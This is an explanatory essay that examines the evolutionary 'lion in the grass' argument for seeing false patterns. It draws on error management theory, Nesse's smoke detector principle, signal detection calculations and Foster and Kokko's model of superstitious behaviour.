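# The Lion in the Grass: Does Evolution Explain Why People See Patterns That Are Not There?

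## The argument and its five premises

The lion argument is an evolutionary explanation of why people see patterns, causes and agents that are not there. (In this literature, an agent is anything that acts on its own, such as a person, an animal or a spirit.) It is usually told as a story in which one of our ancestors is walking through long grass and hears a rustle, which may be a lion or the wind. Running from the wind wastes a little energy, but ignoring a lion can be fatal. Those who ran without being sure therefore left more descendants than those who waited, and we, their descendants, still jump at rustles. On bolder versions of the argument, this is also why we see faces in clouds and plots behind the news.

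The hearer can run or stay, and the noise can come from a lion or from the wind, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | A lion made the noise | The wind made the noise |
|---|---|---|
| The hearer runs | Hit: pays for the run and escapes | False positive: pays for a needless run |
| The hearer stays | False negative: the lion attacks | Correct rejection: pays nothing |

The losses assigned to each outcome follow those in the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse's 2005 paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*. Nesse imagines an impala that hears a noise from behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. A hit and a false positive cause the impala the same loss, because it makes the same run in both cases.

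A false positive, also called a false alarm or, in statistics, a type I error, is taking something to be present when it is not. A false negative, also called a miss or a type II error, is taking something to be absent when it is present.

An invented example shows how base rate, threshold and sensitivity differ. Suppose a forager hears 1,000 rustles in a season and lions make 10 of them. The base rate of lions, meaning the proportion of all rustles, loud or quiet, that lions make, is 1 in 100. Loud rustles are more likely to be lions, but some gusts are loud and some lions are quiet, so she needs a threshold, a strength of evidence at which she runs. With a threshold of middling loudness, she runs from 9 of the lions and 200 of the gusts. With a lower one, she runs from all 10 lions and 500 gusts. With a higher one, she runs from only 50 gusts but misses 4 lions. Moving the threshold reduces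 one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, she needs more sensitivity, meaning a better ability to tell lions from wind. She might then run from 9 lions and only 50 gusts.

A jumpy person and a sharp-eared one can look alike because both run from most lions, but the jumpy one has more false alarms. According to the lion argument, selection made people jumpy by setting the human threshold low. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on the cost ratio, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm.

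### Who made the argument, and what for

Few of the people who developed this reasoning were trying to explain fear of lions. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie was trying to explain religion. Guthrie first sketched the idea in a 1980 article, and *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) proposed that religion is systematic anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human. Guthrie argued that people fall into this habit because the world is ambiguous and they have to bet on some interpretation of it. The best bet is the interpretation that would matter most if it were true, and what matters most to people is usually other people. Guthrie's example is a hiker who does better to mistake a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder, and the motto is "better safe than sorry". The bet can also bring opportunities, since someone who correctly spots another person can try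 to make a friend. Guthrie compared it to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God's existence because the possible prize is much larger than the stake.

Nesse's purpose was medical. Pain, cough, vomiting and anxiety protect the body, yet they often occur when they are doing no good, and doctors can usually suppress them without harm. Nesse wanted to know why selection would make these defences so easy to set off. *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* gives his account of the answer's history, in which the first clear statement came in the 1994 book *Why We Get Sick* and a full paper followed in 2001. The answer is now known as the smoke detector principle. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) limits it to cases in which responding does little harm, failing to respond to a real danger does great harm, and the presence of danger is uncertain. In such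 cases a well-adjusted defence goes off mostly when there is no danger, much as a kitchen smoke detector goes off mostly because of toast. Nesse at first disbelieved the calculations, and he also described the principle as, in the end, a restatement of Pascal's wager.

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied the same reasoning to courtship in *Error Management Theory* (2000). Earlier studies had found that men read more sexual interest into women's behaviour than women did. Haselton and Buss proposed that ancestral men lost some time and effort when a pursuit failed but lost a chance of children when they missed an opportunity, so selection biased men towards seeing interest. They predicted that women would instead underrate men's commitment, because a woman who wrongly believed in it might have had to raise a child alone, while one who wrongly doubted it lost much less.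 Both predictions rest on error management theory, the general claim that selection biases judgement towards whichever error did less harm to reproduction over evolutionary history.

Their first test was a questionnaire for 217 undergraduates. Women rated men as more inclined to avoid commitment than men rated other men (4.52 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale), which fits the prediction. Men saw more sexual interest than women did in behaviour such as smiling at someone at a party (3.70 against 3.39). This second result is weaker support because men gave higher ratings to the behaviour of both sexes, so they may simply see more sexual interest in people generally. A second study, of 289 people, replicated the result on commitment.

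In *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (2000), the psychologist Justin Barrett gave Guthrie's idea its lasting name, the hyperactive agent-detection device. He suggested that people have an evolved tendency to infer an unseen person, animal or spirit from weak evidence. *Belief as explanation* (Willard and Russell-Wilks, 2025) describes how later writers combined this idea with error management. In the combined account, missing an agent could be fatal and a false alarm does little harm, so people came to detect agents everywhere, and some of the agents they could not find became ghosts and gods.

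The version most people know dates from 2008, when the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko published a mathematical model of how selection can favour acting on false associations. The press took it up as an explanation of superstition. In O'Connell's newspaper article *Lucky for some*, Foster gave the example of pigeons, which take flight at a handclap although they can tell it from a gunshot. Hopkin's podcast script, *Superstitious Behavior Makes Evolutionary Sense*, described an animal that cannot tell a rustle in the grass from a breeze in the trees and so learns to flee from both. Discover's *20 things you didnt know about superstition* used the example of a hungry lion in the grass.

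Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, made the broadest claims. His 2000 book *How We Believe* had already described brains as "belief engines" that connect dots whether or not the connection is real. In the column *Patternicity*, Shermer (2008) coined that word for the tendency to find meaningful patterns in meaningless noise, and presented Foster and Kokko's model as a test of the theory. The column uses the example of a rustle in the grass, but it opens with what the example is supposed to explain: seeing a face on Mars or the Virgin Mary on the side of a building, hearing dead people speak through a radio receiver, and believing that the American government was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001.

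Writers on the subject add superstition to these errors, as Foster did, along with illusory causes, where someone links two unrelated events. A gambler who reads a lucky run into a series of fair coin tosses has also found a pattern in noise, by Shermer's definition. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, open with a catalogue of failings, including a poor grasp of chance, before arguing that some biases are not defects.

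### The five premises

The argument that connects an ancestor in the grass to a modern conspiracy theorist has five steps, which popular versions usually don't separate.

1. *The evidence was ambiguous, so some error was unavoidable.* This is common ground. Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist*, a paper of 2006, put it as a condition: the same evidence must be possible both when the danger is there and when it is not. A stick has many of the properties of a snake. If sticks and snakes never looked alike, nobody would need a threshold and there would be nothing for a bias to do. The condition also limits the argument, because the need for false alarms shrinks as the evidence improves. An animal that hears better can, as Nesse points out, have fewer false alarms without giving up any safety.

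2. *Missing a real danger cost more than a false alarm.* For predators hardly anyone objects. Even Willard and Russell-Wilks, who reject the use that Barrett and others make of it, grant that the cost reasoning looks sound when the subject is threats. But it has to be established afresh for each kind of judgement, since the costs can run the other way. They do in Haselton and Buss's own account of women and commitment, and they do in science, where researchers usually treat a false discovery as worse than a missed one. Danger alone does not settle the matter either. In the snake example that Haselton and Nettle work through, with nine sticks for every snake, an animal facing snakes that are barely harmful does best with a bias against seeing them. So the premise supports over-detection of lions. Whether it supports over-detection of patterns in general depends on what it once cost to miss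 a pattern and to imagine one, and the story about the grass contains no information about that.

3. *Selection therefore favoured minds that over-detect, in belief and not only in action.* Here the serious disagreement begins. A forager who is quite sure that the rustle is probably wind can still run, because a small chance of a lion is reason enough. She behaves as if there were a lion and believes nothing false. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, accept that costs should shape behaviour in this way and deny that biased behaviour is, on its own, evidence of biased belief. Part of the trouble is a definition. When Haselton and Nettle write of adopting a belief they mean behaving or reasoning as if it were true, and the belief need not be conscious, so on their usage the forager who runs has in a sense already formed the belief. The psychologist Bruce Hood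 raised a similar difficulty about Foster and Kokko's paper, telling O'Connell that the model "says nothing about the psychology of superstitious belief". The point matters a good deal, because the modern errors on the list are mostly beliefs. Someone who thinks that a government staged an attack on its own people is not just taking precautions.

4. *The same tendency operates today, far beyond predators.* This premise is disputed too, and it contains two claims. One is that people now alive over-detect. For agents, Willard and Russell-Wilks report that nearly thirty years of research has produced no compelling evidence of it, and that in some experiments people leaned towards seeing no agent when the cues were unclear. The other claim is that a bias which evolved for one kind of danger spreads to coin tosses and politics. Shermer covers that distance in a single step, from the cheapness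 of mistaking wind for a predator to selection for believing that most patterns are real. Error management theory, which people often cite for this, sits awkwardly with it. Haselton and Buss argue that selection tends to build specialised mechanisms, each suited to its own problem, and in their 2000 paper they predicted that men's bias would be corrected when the woman in question was a sister. A bias that fine-grained is a poor candidate for leaking into everything. They also thought it too early, in 2003, to say whether the theory would account for the wider range of biases that psychologists had collected. Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Rationality*, later sorted the evidence of bias into three categories, and error management is only one of them.

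5. *It is therefore what explains, and perhaps excuses, modern errors.* Both halves are disputed. As an explanation the lion argument has rivals. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put many errors of judgement down to mental short cuts, which people need because their time and computing power are limited. Willard and Russell-Wilks trace gods and spirits to a deliberate and effortful search for explanations, in which people fall back on minds and motives when they can find no simpler cause. Neither account needs a cheap error and an expensive one. As for the excuse, Haselton and Buss hold that some biases "should not be viewed as flaws at all", because the proper standard for a mind is whether it solved the problems its owners faced, and logic is the wrong yardstick. Shermer starts from much the same evolutionary story and draws nearly the opposite lesson. Selection never gave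 people what the column calls a "Baloney Detection Network", since believing baloney seldom killed anyone, and that is why they need science, with its replications and its reviewers, to find the mistakes for them.

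## When a false alarm is worth its cost

The lion story's first two premises, ambiguous evidence and dangerous misses, are not quite enough to make our ancestors jumpy, though people who tell the story usually assume they are. Signal detection theory gives a numerical answer to how jumpy an ancestor should have been. Engineers use this mathematics to separate signals from noise, and biologists have applied it to predators, poisons and infections.

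### From costs to a threshold

Take a forager who has just heard a rustle, and let P be the probability that a lion made it, given how loud it was. She can go wrong in two ways. If she runs, she is wrong with probability 1 − P and loses F, the cost of a needless run. If she stays, she is wrong with probability P and loses M, the harm that the lion does her beyond the cost of the run that would have saved her. Running is the better bet when staying has the larger expected loss:

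P × M > (1 − P) × F

The cost ratio z is M divided by F. Dividing both sides by F turns the condition into P × z > 1 − P, and collecting the terms in P gives the rule:

Run when P > 1/(1 + z)

If the two errors cost the same, z is 1, and she should run only when a lion is likelier than not. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, she should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If it costs 200 times as much, anything above 1 in 201 will do. Up to this point the popular story is right, since a costlier miss always lowers the degree of proof she needs. (Foster and Kokko's condition for acting on a false association, pb > c, is a close relative, and both concern what to do, whatever one believes.)

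P mixes two things, though: how often lions make rustles at all, and how much this rustle sounded like a lion. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, separates them. The odds on a lion after the rustle equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a lion is than the wind to make a rustle of that loudness. In the language of odds, the rule above is to run when the odds on a lion are better than 1 to z. Putting the two together gives:

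Run when the likelihood ratio > (odds against a lion) / z

The odds against a lion depend only on the base rate. If lions cause 1% of rustles, the odds are 99 to 1, so 99 is the number to divide by z. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same formula, with payoffs in place of z, and then shows where it can mislead.

Because only the quotient matters, a danger's rarity can offset its seriousness. If z equals the odds against a lion, the likelihood ratio needed is exactly 1, and the forager should run only from sounds that a lion is more likely than the wind to make. If z is larger than the odds, she should also run from some sounds that are more typical of the wind. If z is smaller, she should ignore some sounds that are more typical of a lion. The second premise requires z to be greater than 1, but the conclusion people draw from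 it requires z to be greater than the odds against a lion, which is a much stronger condition when lions are rare.

### A thousand rustles

Suppose that the forager again hears 1,000 rustles in a season, 10 of them from lions, and that their loudness follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 for wind and 1 for lions, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Zero is the loudness of an average gust, so a negative number means a quieter rustle. The likelihood ratio at loudness x is then e^(x − ½). It equals 1 at a loudness of 0.5, midway between the two means, and is multiplied by about 2.7 with each further unit. The best threshold is where the ratio equals 99/z, which is at x = ½ + ln(99/z).

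The table compares two cost ratios. Its costs are in units of one needless run and count only the losses that come from errors.

| | z = 20 | z = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lion above which she should run | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 4.95 | 0.495 |
| Loudness threshold | 2.10 | −0.20 |
| Needless runs, out of 990 gusts | 18 | 575 |
| Lions escaped, out of 10 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Needless runs per lion escaped | 13 | 65 |
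| Cost of the best rule | 191 | 804 |
| Cost of always running | 990 | 990 |
| Cost of never running | 200 | 2,000 |

When z is 200, she runs from 58% of the gusts and 89% of the lions, which means about 65 needless runs for each lion she escapes. She is the jumpy ancestor of the story, and she is right to run this often. Her total loss, from 575 needless runs and the one lion or so that she misses, is about 804 units, compared with 990 if she ran from every rustle and 2,000 if she ignored them all.

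With z at 20, a miss is still 20 times as bad as a false alarm, yet the best policy is nearly the opposite. She should run from under 2% of the gusts, which means staying put for 86% of the lions. This rule loses 191 units, hardly better than the 200 she would lose by never running, while always running would lose about five times as much. Over-detection therefore does not follow just because misses are much worse than false alarms. Haselton and Nettle's example of barely harmful snakes is a milder version of the same case.

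Even at z = 20, her false alarms outnumber her misses 18 to 9, and 13 of every 14 runs are needless. This happens because gusts are 99 times as common as lions, but someone who saw only her runs would call her jumpy. At z = 10, she would make about 3 false alarms and miss nearly all 10 lions. A high share of false alarms among an animal's flights is therefore poor evidence of a low threshold, because an animal with a high threshold will have one too when the danger is rare.

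The distance between the two bell curves measures the first premise, ambiguity. If lions averaged a loudness of 2 and z were still 200, the best rule would reduce the forager's needless runs from 575 to 256, and she would escape slightly more lions, 91% of them. If the curves lay on top of each other, loudness would carry no information, and she would do best to run from every rustle when z was above 99 and from none when it was below.

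### The smoke detector principle

Nesse reached the same rule from medicine. The rule is simplest for an all-or-none defence, such as vomiting or a panic attack, which the body mounts in full or not at all. If the defence costs CD and the harm it prevents costs CH, the body should respond whenever the probability of harm exceeds CD/CH. This equals the threshold 1/(1 + z), where z is CH/CD minus 1 because an animal that flees from a real lion still bears the cost of running.

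The simple form assumes that the defence works perfectly. *What's Your Law?* (Nesse, 2004) gives a version without this assumption, in which a response is worthwhile whenever the defence does less harm than it is expected to prevent. If running averted only half the damage that lions do, the chance of a lion would have to be twice as high before running was worthwhile. If running does nothing to reduce a harm, it is not worthwhile, however bad that harm would be. This is easy to overlook because running so obviously helps against lions. Anyone who extends the argument to other errors needs to show that the supposed alarm led people to do something that helped.

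Nesse illustrates the smoke detector principle with an animal that uses 300 kilocalories to flee in panic but would suffer harm equivalent to 300,000 kilocalories in an attack. Because the harm is 1,000 times greater, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. Nesse concludes that 999 of every 1,000 flights at that threshold will be false alarms.

The figure of 999 applies only to the faintest noise worth running from. Louder noises are more likely to be predators, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all flights. In the example with z = 200, a rustle at the threshold leads to 200 needless runs for each real lion, but the figure for all the rustles she runs from is 65. The difference can be much larger. Nesse also works through some cases with bell curves two standard deviations apart. When the harm is 10 times as bad as the defence and danger is behind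 half of the cues, 37% of responses are false alarms. When the harm is 1,000 times as bad, the share rises to 50%, and it reaches 89% if danger is also behind only a tenth of the cues. In a short 2018 restatement, Nesse doesn't distinguish responses at the threshold from all responses, and concludes from a 100-calorie flight and a 10,000-calorie attack that 99% of all responses will be false.

Nesse also thinks that sharper senses would improve matters "only a little". Doubling the distance between the curves in the last of those cases lowers the share of false alarms from 89% to 65%. On his own assumptions, the proportion of harmless cues that the animal responds to also drops, from 91% to about 21%, although he says it would stay the same. An animal with better hearing would therefore avoid most of its needless flights, so the principle depends on the first premise more than Nesse's discussion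 suggests.

The result also depends on the base rate. Even at a ratio of 1,000 to 1, if predators made only one noise in 10,000, the animal should wait for a sound that a given noise from a predator is about ten times as likely to have as a given noise from a harmless source. The real ratio and base rate are mostly guesswork. The 300,000 kilocalories are an assumption for the example, and Nesse concedes that the harm from failing to flee is hard to estimate. In 2005 he had also found no measurements, for any of the body's defences, of how much the cues of danger overlap with those of harmless things. He argues indirectly that the two must usually be separable, because people's alarms are not going off all the time.

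Many defences vary in strength, which changes the calculation. Twice as much coughing does not clear twice as much infection, so the best amount of cough, pain or fever is the point at which a little more would do as much harm as good. Since a body will seldom hit that point exactly, it should err on whichever side does less damage. Usually that means too much defence, but sometimes it means too little, as with fever, where a few extra degrees can bring on seizures, or diarrhoea, where the loss of fluid can kill. A forager's responses also vary in strength, because she can lift her head and listen before she runs. Listening takes less time and energy than running, so if it protects her reasonably well, it should have a much lower threshold, and we would expect her to stop and listen far more often than she runs.

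### What a false alarm costs

The cost of a false alarm, one half of the cost ratio, can be measured, at least in birds. *Variability in the area, energy and time costs of wintering waders* (Collop, Stillman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on the Wash, a large tidal bay in eastern England. Two observers walked towards a feeding bird until it flew, then timed how long it took to settle. They did this 677 times with ten species. The observers meant no harm, so each flight was in effect a false alarm.

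Each time walkers made it fly, the average bird lost between 27 seconds of feeding time, for the sanderling, and 75 seconds, for the curlew. That includes the time it spent watching the walkers, flying, and pausing after it landed before feeding again. Each flight used less than a tenth of one percent of the bird's daily energy needs in every species. The loss of feeding time was also small. Depending on the species and the tide, a bird would have to take off between 38 and 162 times in a day to lose 5% of its feeding time, and most of the birds there could probably make up that much.

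So a single false alarm does little harm, much as Nesse supposed, but a policy that produces many of them can do a lot. If a wader met the forager's 1,000 rustles in one day and followed the rule for z = 200, it would take off about 580 times and, on these figures, lose between a fifth and three quarters of its feeding time. The later flights would harm it far more than the first ones, because by then it would be hungry.

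The birds on the Wash seem to respond to this. When the wind chill was worse, they let the walkers come closer, flew for less time and went back to feeding sooner. Birds need more energy in cold weather, so losing feeding time harms them more, which lowers z and should raise the threshold. *Determinants of false alarms in staging flocks of semipalmated sandpipers* (Beauchamp, 2010) starts from the same expectation, that false alarms should become rarer as fleeing takes more energy.

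False alarms also have drawbacks that are harder to measure in seconds or calories. A forager who is watching one bush is not watching the others. *When Is General Wariness Favored in Avoiding Multiple Predator Types?* (Brilot, Bateson and colleagues, 2012) discusses an earlier model by the ecologist Lima in which an animal looking out for one kind of predator may be unable to detect another, so a false alarm about the first can cause it to miss the second. An easily frightened animal is also easy to cheat. Pied babblers, which are African birds, take flight at drongos' alarm calls. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, the drongos sometimes call when there is no danger and steal the food the babblers leave behind.

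Fear may do lasting damage. *Fear of Predators Suppresses Neurogenesis in the Brains of Wild Songbirds* reports that fear reduced the growth of new brain cells in an experiment with 12 captive chickadees, though with so few birds the size of the effect is uncertain. Frank (2023), in *Disease from opposing forces in regulatory control*, points out that a trigger quick enough to protect against danger will give false signals, so the body needs strong controls to hold it back, and diseases of immunity and behaviour arise when the two fall out of balance. A false alarm is still far less harmful than meeting a lion, but F includes more than the effort of a short run, and it depends on the animal's state.

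### When the danger is still there tomorrow

The rule treats each rustle as the only one the forager will ever hear. Trimmer and colleagues replaced that single decision with a long series. In each period of their model, an animal receives an ambiguous signal and either feeds or flees. It uses one unit of energy per period and takes in two if it feeds. It dies if it feeds while a predator is present or if its reserves run out, and it succeeds if its reserves reach the level at which it can reproduce.

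The cost ratio can now be calculated from the model, whereas Nesse had to assume one. Suppose that a predator is present 10% of the time and the animal is halfway to its goal. Its chance of eventual success is 90.4% if it feeds safely, 85.6% if it flees and zero if the predator catches it. A needless flight lowers that chance by 4.9 percentage points and a miss lowers it by 85.6, so the cost ratio, z, is about 17.5. Because z is greater than the 9 to 1 odds against a predator, the animal should lean towards fleeing. It does best to flee from about a quarter of harmless signals. So far, this agrees with Nesse's smoke detector principle, though the result is less extreme.

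The surprise comes when predators become more common. By the standard formula the odds against a predator fall, so the animal should flee more readily. In the model it should flee less readily. McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, show why with a simpler version in which the animal cannot starve. Let θ be its probability of ever raising its reserves by one step. If it feeds safely now, it is one step up. If it flees, it drops one step, and it must then climb two to reach the same place, which it will manage with probability θ². If a predator catches it, it never gets there. Counting success as 1, a false alarm costs 1 − θ² and a miss costs θ², so that

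z = θ² / (1 − θ²)

More predators mean a smaller θ and therefore a smaller cost ratio, z. For signals that average 0 when no predator is present and 2 when one is, their equations give a z of about 20 when predators are present 10% of the time and about 6.5 when they are present 20% of the time. The odds against a predator fall from 9 to 1 to 4 to 1, but z falls proportionally more, so the likelihood ratio that justifies fleeing rises from about 0.46 to 0.62. An animal in the more dangerous place should therefore be bolder.

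An animal that flees has to come back and feed later. If it will be in as much danger then as it is now, it has gained little by leaving, and because fleeing burns energy, it will have to come back more often.

The reversal disappears if fleeing does not change the animal's reserves. It also disappears if the danger is likely to pass soon, because then waiting makes the animal safer. If the animal can die of causes beyond its control, such as disease, the relationship becomes U-shaped. Where predators are very rare, the animal should need a strong signal to flee, since most alarms are false and delay has its own risk. Where they are somewhat more common, it should flee most readily. Where they are everywhere, it should again need a stronger signal, because it cannot keep running. McNamara and Trimmer accept that the standard rule is "perfectly sound" for a single decision with fixed payoffs.

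Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that had lived with high risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues than fish from safer surroundings, though they say the evidence overall is mixed. Holen and Sherratt (2021), in *Coping with Danger and Deception*, reviewed models of repeated encounters from several fields and found that a higher chance of something bad can make the best response stronger or weaker. For it to become weaker, the harm has to be proportional to what the animal has to lose, rather than a fixed amount. Death by a predator seems to qualify, since the animal loses its future, which is worth less in a dangerous place.

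These models leave the second premise of the lion argument intact, because in all of them a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. But they make it unsafe to infer a nervous mind from a dangerous past. A forager who runs from a lion in one patch of grass can come back in an hour, whereas in a landscape full of lions the danger lasts, and people who lived there may have done best to ignore many suspicious rustles. Inferring circumstances from behaviour is also unsafe. Trimmer and colleagues point out that if one of two animals reacts more fearfully to the same ambiguous signal, it may be the one that regards its surroundings as safer.

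### More than one kind of predator

Brilot and colleagues asked when fear of one danger should make an animal jumpy about everything, which the lion story is often told as if it should. In their model, a small bird may face a cat, a hawk, both or neither. It gets two cues, such as a rustle and a shadow, and can keep feeding, fly into a tree to escape a cat or dive into dense cover to escape a hawk. They define general wariness as a higher chance of hawks making the bird quicker to flee from signs of a cat, even though the chance of a cat is unchanged.

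With their starting numbers, the base rate happens to cancel the cost of a miss. Evasive action costs the bird 1 and failing to escape costs it 10, so a missed hawk is nine times as bad as a false alarm (z = 9). But each predator is present only a tenth of the time, so the odds of an empty scene against a lone hawk are also 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio needed is therefore exactly 1, and the bird has no reason to be biased toward either fleeing or staying.

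Whether a bird benefits from general wariness depends mainly on how much the wrong response protects it. Suppose it escapes cats by flying into a tree and hawks by diving into cover. If neither response helps against the other predator, the bird should judge each danger separately. If one response offers some protection against both, signs of either predator should make the bird readier to use it. General wariness also helps when one predator is much less dangerous than the other. The bird should then treat faint signs of the less dangerous predator as a reason to guard against the more dangerous one, because it loses little by guarding against the wrong one.

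Brilot and colleagues had expected that general wariness would also be useful when the bird could not easily tell its predators apart, but they found that this makes no difference. A bird that is unsure whether it faces a cat or a hawk should still act against the more likely predator, unless a single action would work against both.

This limits how far the lion argument extends. Running from a rustle protects against lions, leopards and hostile strangers, so a forager who hears that strangers are nearby has good reason to become jumpier about rustles in general. But nothing she would do about a lion helps her with a run of coin tosses. On this model, the fact that rustles and coin tosses are both ambiguous evidence would not be a reason for wariness about one to spread to the other. Someone who thinks it did spread needs another reason, such as that evolution could not build separate thresholds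 for separate problems.

Only a few studies have tested the prediction directly, and Brilot and colleagues call the support tentative. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards and eagles, which they have to escape in incompatible ways. When researchers played one call repeatedly until it drew no reaction, the monkeys' indifference carried over to other calls about the same class of predator but not to calls about the other class. Crimson rosellas, an Australian parrot, changed how they kept watch after hearing birds of prey, but they let a person walk just as close before they flew, as one would expect if escaping a hawk and escaping a person are different problems.

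The model also covers harmless animals that resemble dangerous ones. Suppose the hawk is no threat but weakly produces the cue that the bird associates with cats. Signs of the hawk should then make the bird slower to flee from a possible cat, because the hawk could explain the cue. If a forager knows that warthogs also move through long grass and hears a grunt with the rustle, she should likewise need a louder rustle before she runs.

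## How selection can favour acting on false associations

In the calculations so far, every rustle had some chance of being a lion. In superstition in the strict sense, the thing people react to has no connection with what they fear or hope for. A broken mirror never brings bad luck, so the threshold rule gives no reason to act on it, however terrible the bad luck would be, because any harm multiplied by a probability of zero is zero. To extend the lion argument to superstition, we also need to explain why selection would leave animals responding to things that never signal danger.

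Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko tried to supply that step with a model that newspapers covered in 2008. The printed paper is Foster and Kokko (2009), *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*. The term "superstition-like" suggests that much of the behaviour it describes only resembles superstition.

### Betting on a link that may be real

The model begins with an event that may signal another, such as movement in the grass and the arrival of a predator. Let p be the probability that the two really go together on a given occasion. An animal that responds pays a cost c every time and gains a benefit b when the link holds. Selection favours responding when

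pb > c

Foster and Kokko call this a mixture of Pascal's wager and Hamilton's rule. Hamilton's rule, the biologist W. D. Hamilton's condition for helping a relative, has the same form, with the closeness of the relationship in place of p. The inequality is also the threshold rule, with c/b as the threshold.

Foster and Kokko accept that an animal following this rule is making a good bet and isn't superstitious in the strict sense. They also point out that a link can be too improbable to be worth acting on. Suppose c is equally likely to be any fraction of b from 0 to 20%. If a link holds 2% of the time, responding is worthwhile in only a tenth of cases, so the animal makes few responses, though nearly all of them are mistaken. If it holds 20% of the time, responding is always worthwhile, and four responses in five are mistaken. If it holds 90% of the time, responding is always worthwhile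 and seldom mistaken. Errors are therefore most common at low to moderate probabilities. Selection will rarely favour acting on a very improbable link, because an animal can gain at most the rest of its life and the offspring it would produce, unlike the infinite prize that offsets a tiny probability in Pascal's wager.

### Grass and trees

Foster and Kokko add a second sound to their model so that the animal can respond to something that never signals danger. Movement in the grass means a predator with probability p, while movement in the trees is always the wind. The animal mistakes each sound for the other with probability a. It can ignore both, run only when it thinks the sound came from the grass, or run from both.

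In their published case a is 0.3, c is 0.1, b is 1, and the two sounds are equally common. Over one sound of each kind, an animal that runs only from what it hears as grass runs from the real grass sound 70% of the time, for an average benefit of 0.7p. It also runs from the tree sound 30% of the time, so it runs once on average and loses 0.1. Its payoff is 0.7p − 0.1, which is better than never running when p is above 1/7. An animal that runs from both sounds never misses a predator but always runs twice, so its payoff is p − 0.2. That is the better policy when 0.3p is greater than 0.1, or p is above 1/3.

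The table gives the average payoff for each pair of sounds at three values of p. The last column is for an animal that never confuses grass with trees.

| Chance that moving grass means a predator | Ignore both | Run from "grass" only | Run from both | Run from grass only, perfect hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0 | −0.016 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

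In the bottom row, the animal does best to flee from moving trees, even though they never hide a predator. Selection favours this false association only because of the confusion. With perfect hearing (a = 0), running from trees lowers fitness at any value of p. The top row shows a less famous result, that confusion can also stop an animal from acting on a real association. When grass means a predator 12% of the time, an animal with perfect hearing should run from it and one with poor hearing should not.

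A simpler calculation shows why the animal benefits from the false association. Of the sounds that the animal hears as trees, 30% are really grass, so the chance that a predator is behind such a sound is 0.3p. Putting that probability into the original inequality gives 0.3p × b > c, so p > 1/3 again. The animal that runs from trees is still making the first kind of bet, on grass that it has misheard. It looks superstitious to an observer who can tell the sounds apart, but the sounds that it hears as trees do carry some risk.

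This makes the step from weak evidence to no evidence smaller than it seems. But someone who avoids black cats can tell a black cat from a lion, so to apply the model to that person, one has to say what dangerous thing the cat is being confused with, and how often. If a were below 0.1 in the published case, selection would never favour running from trees, even if every movement in the grass were a predator. The same is true with a at 0.3 if trees moved four times as often as grass, because fewer than one in ten of the sounds heard as trees would then be grass. In most places, wind probably moves trees much more often than that.

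Animals can confuse causes as well as sounds. Foster and Kokko argue that animals which cannot work out a separate probability for each pair of events may do best to lump false links together with true ones. Sandberg and Fisher's study of food taboos, *Never eat a Pigeon with a Pumpkin* (2024), gives a human example. If people find it hard to tell safe mushrooms from poisonous ones, a rule that all mushrooms are dangerous is false but sensible. In the extreme case, an animal stops using information altogether. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), Turner, Morgan and Griffiths call this being perpetually prepared. Their example is a poisonous animal, which is protected from predators without having to detect them but has to make the poison even when no predators are around.

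Foster and Kokko were clear that they were modelling behaviour, not the psychology behind it, and that they had left out culture. A critical essay, *Evolution of the obvious*, treats the absence of psychology as a fatal flaw. It argues that superstitions involve warnings, prophecy, and good and evil, so a rule about fleeing from noises leaves out what makes them superstitions. The essay also objects that the choice of payoffs "hardwired" the model's conclusion, and that the model takes for granted that offspring inherit a tendency to superstition. The objection about payoffs is fair to the basic inequality, which could hardly have come out otherwise. It is less fair to the grass and trees example, where the interesting result is how easily the false association stops being advantageous.

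Its best objection is that the model has no term for how many false associations an animal holds. Believing that spilt salt is unlucky does very little harm, but a hundred such beliefs at once, some of them in conflict, could do much more. One can extend the model by adding up the harms, but the result gives little support to the popular version, since each extra superstition would need its own resemblance to some real danger to offset the harm it does.

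### Superstition as a by-product of learning

People learn superstitions such as avoiding ladders, so it may be better to ask how selection shaped learning. The biologists Jan Beck and Wolfgang Forstmeier took this approach in a 2007 paper, without equations. According to Scientific American, they concluded that superstition is the inevitable result of an adaptive learning strategy.

Beck and Forstmeier argue that anyone who learns from coincidences has to decide how striking a coincidence must be before it counts, much as a scientist picks a significance level. If a learner treats a coincidence as a real link whenever chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20, she will come to believe in about five false connections for every 100 pairs of unrelated events. She could prevent this only by being so strict that she learned almost nothing. Beck and Forstmeier add that learners also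 judge a coincidence against what they already think about how the world works, which is why the same event can convince one person and not another.

This claim differs from Foster and Kokko's, and I think it is easier to defend for ordinary superstitions because it does not require any particular superstition to have been beneficial.

 

Selection only had to favour a learning rule that worked well on the whole, and the superstitions came with it.

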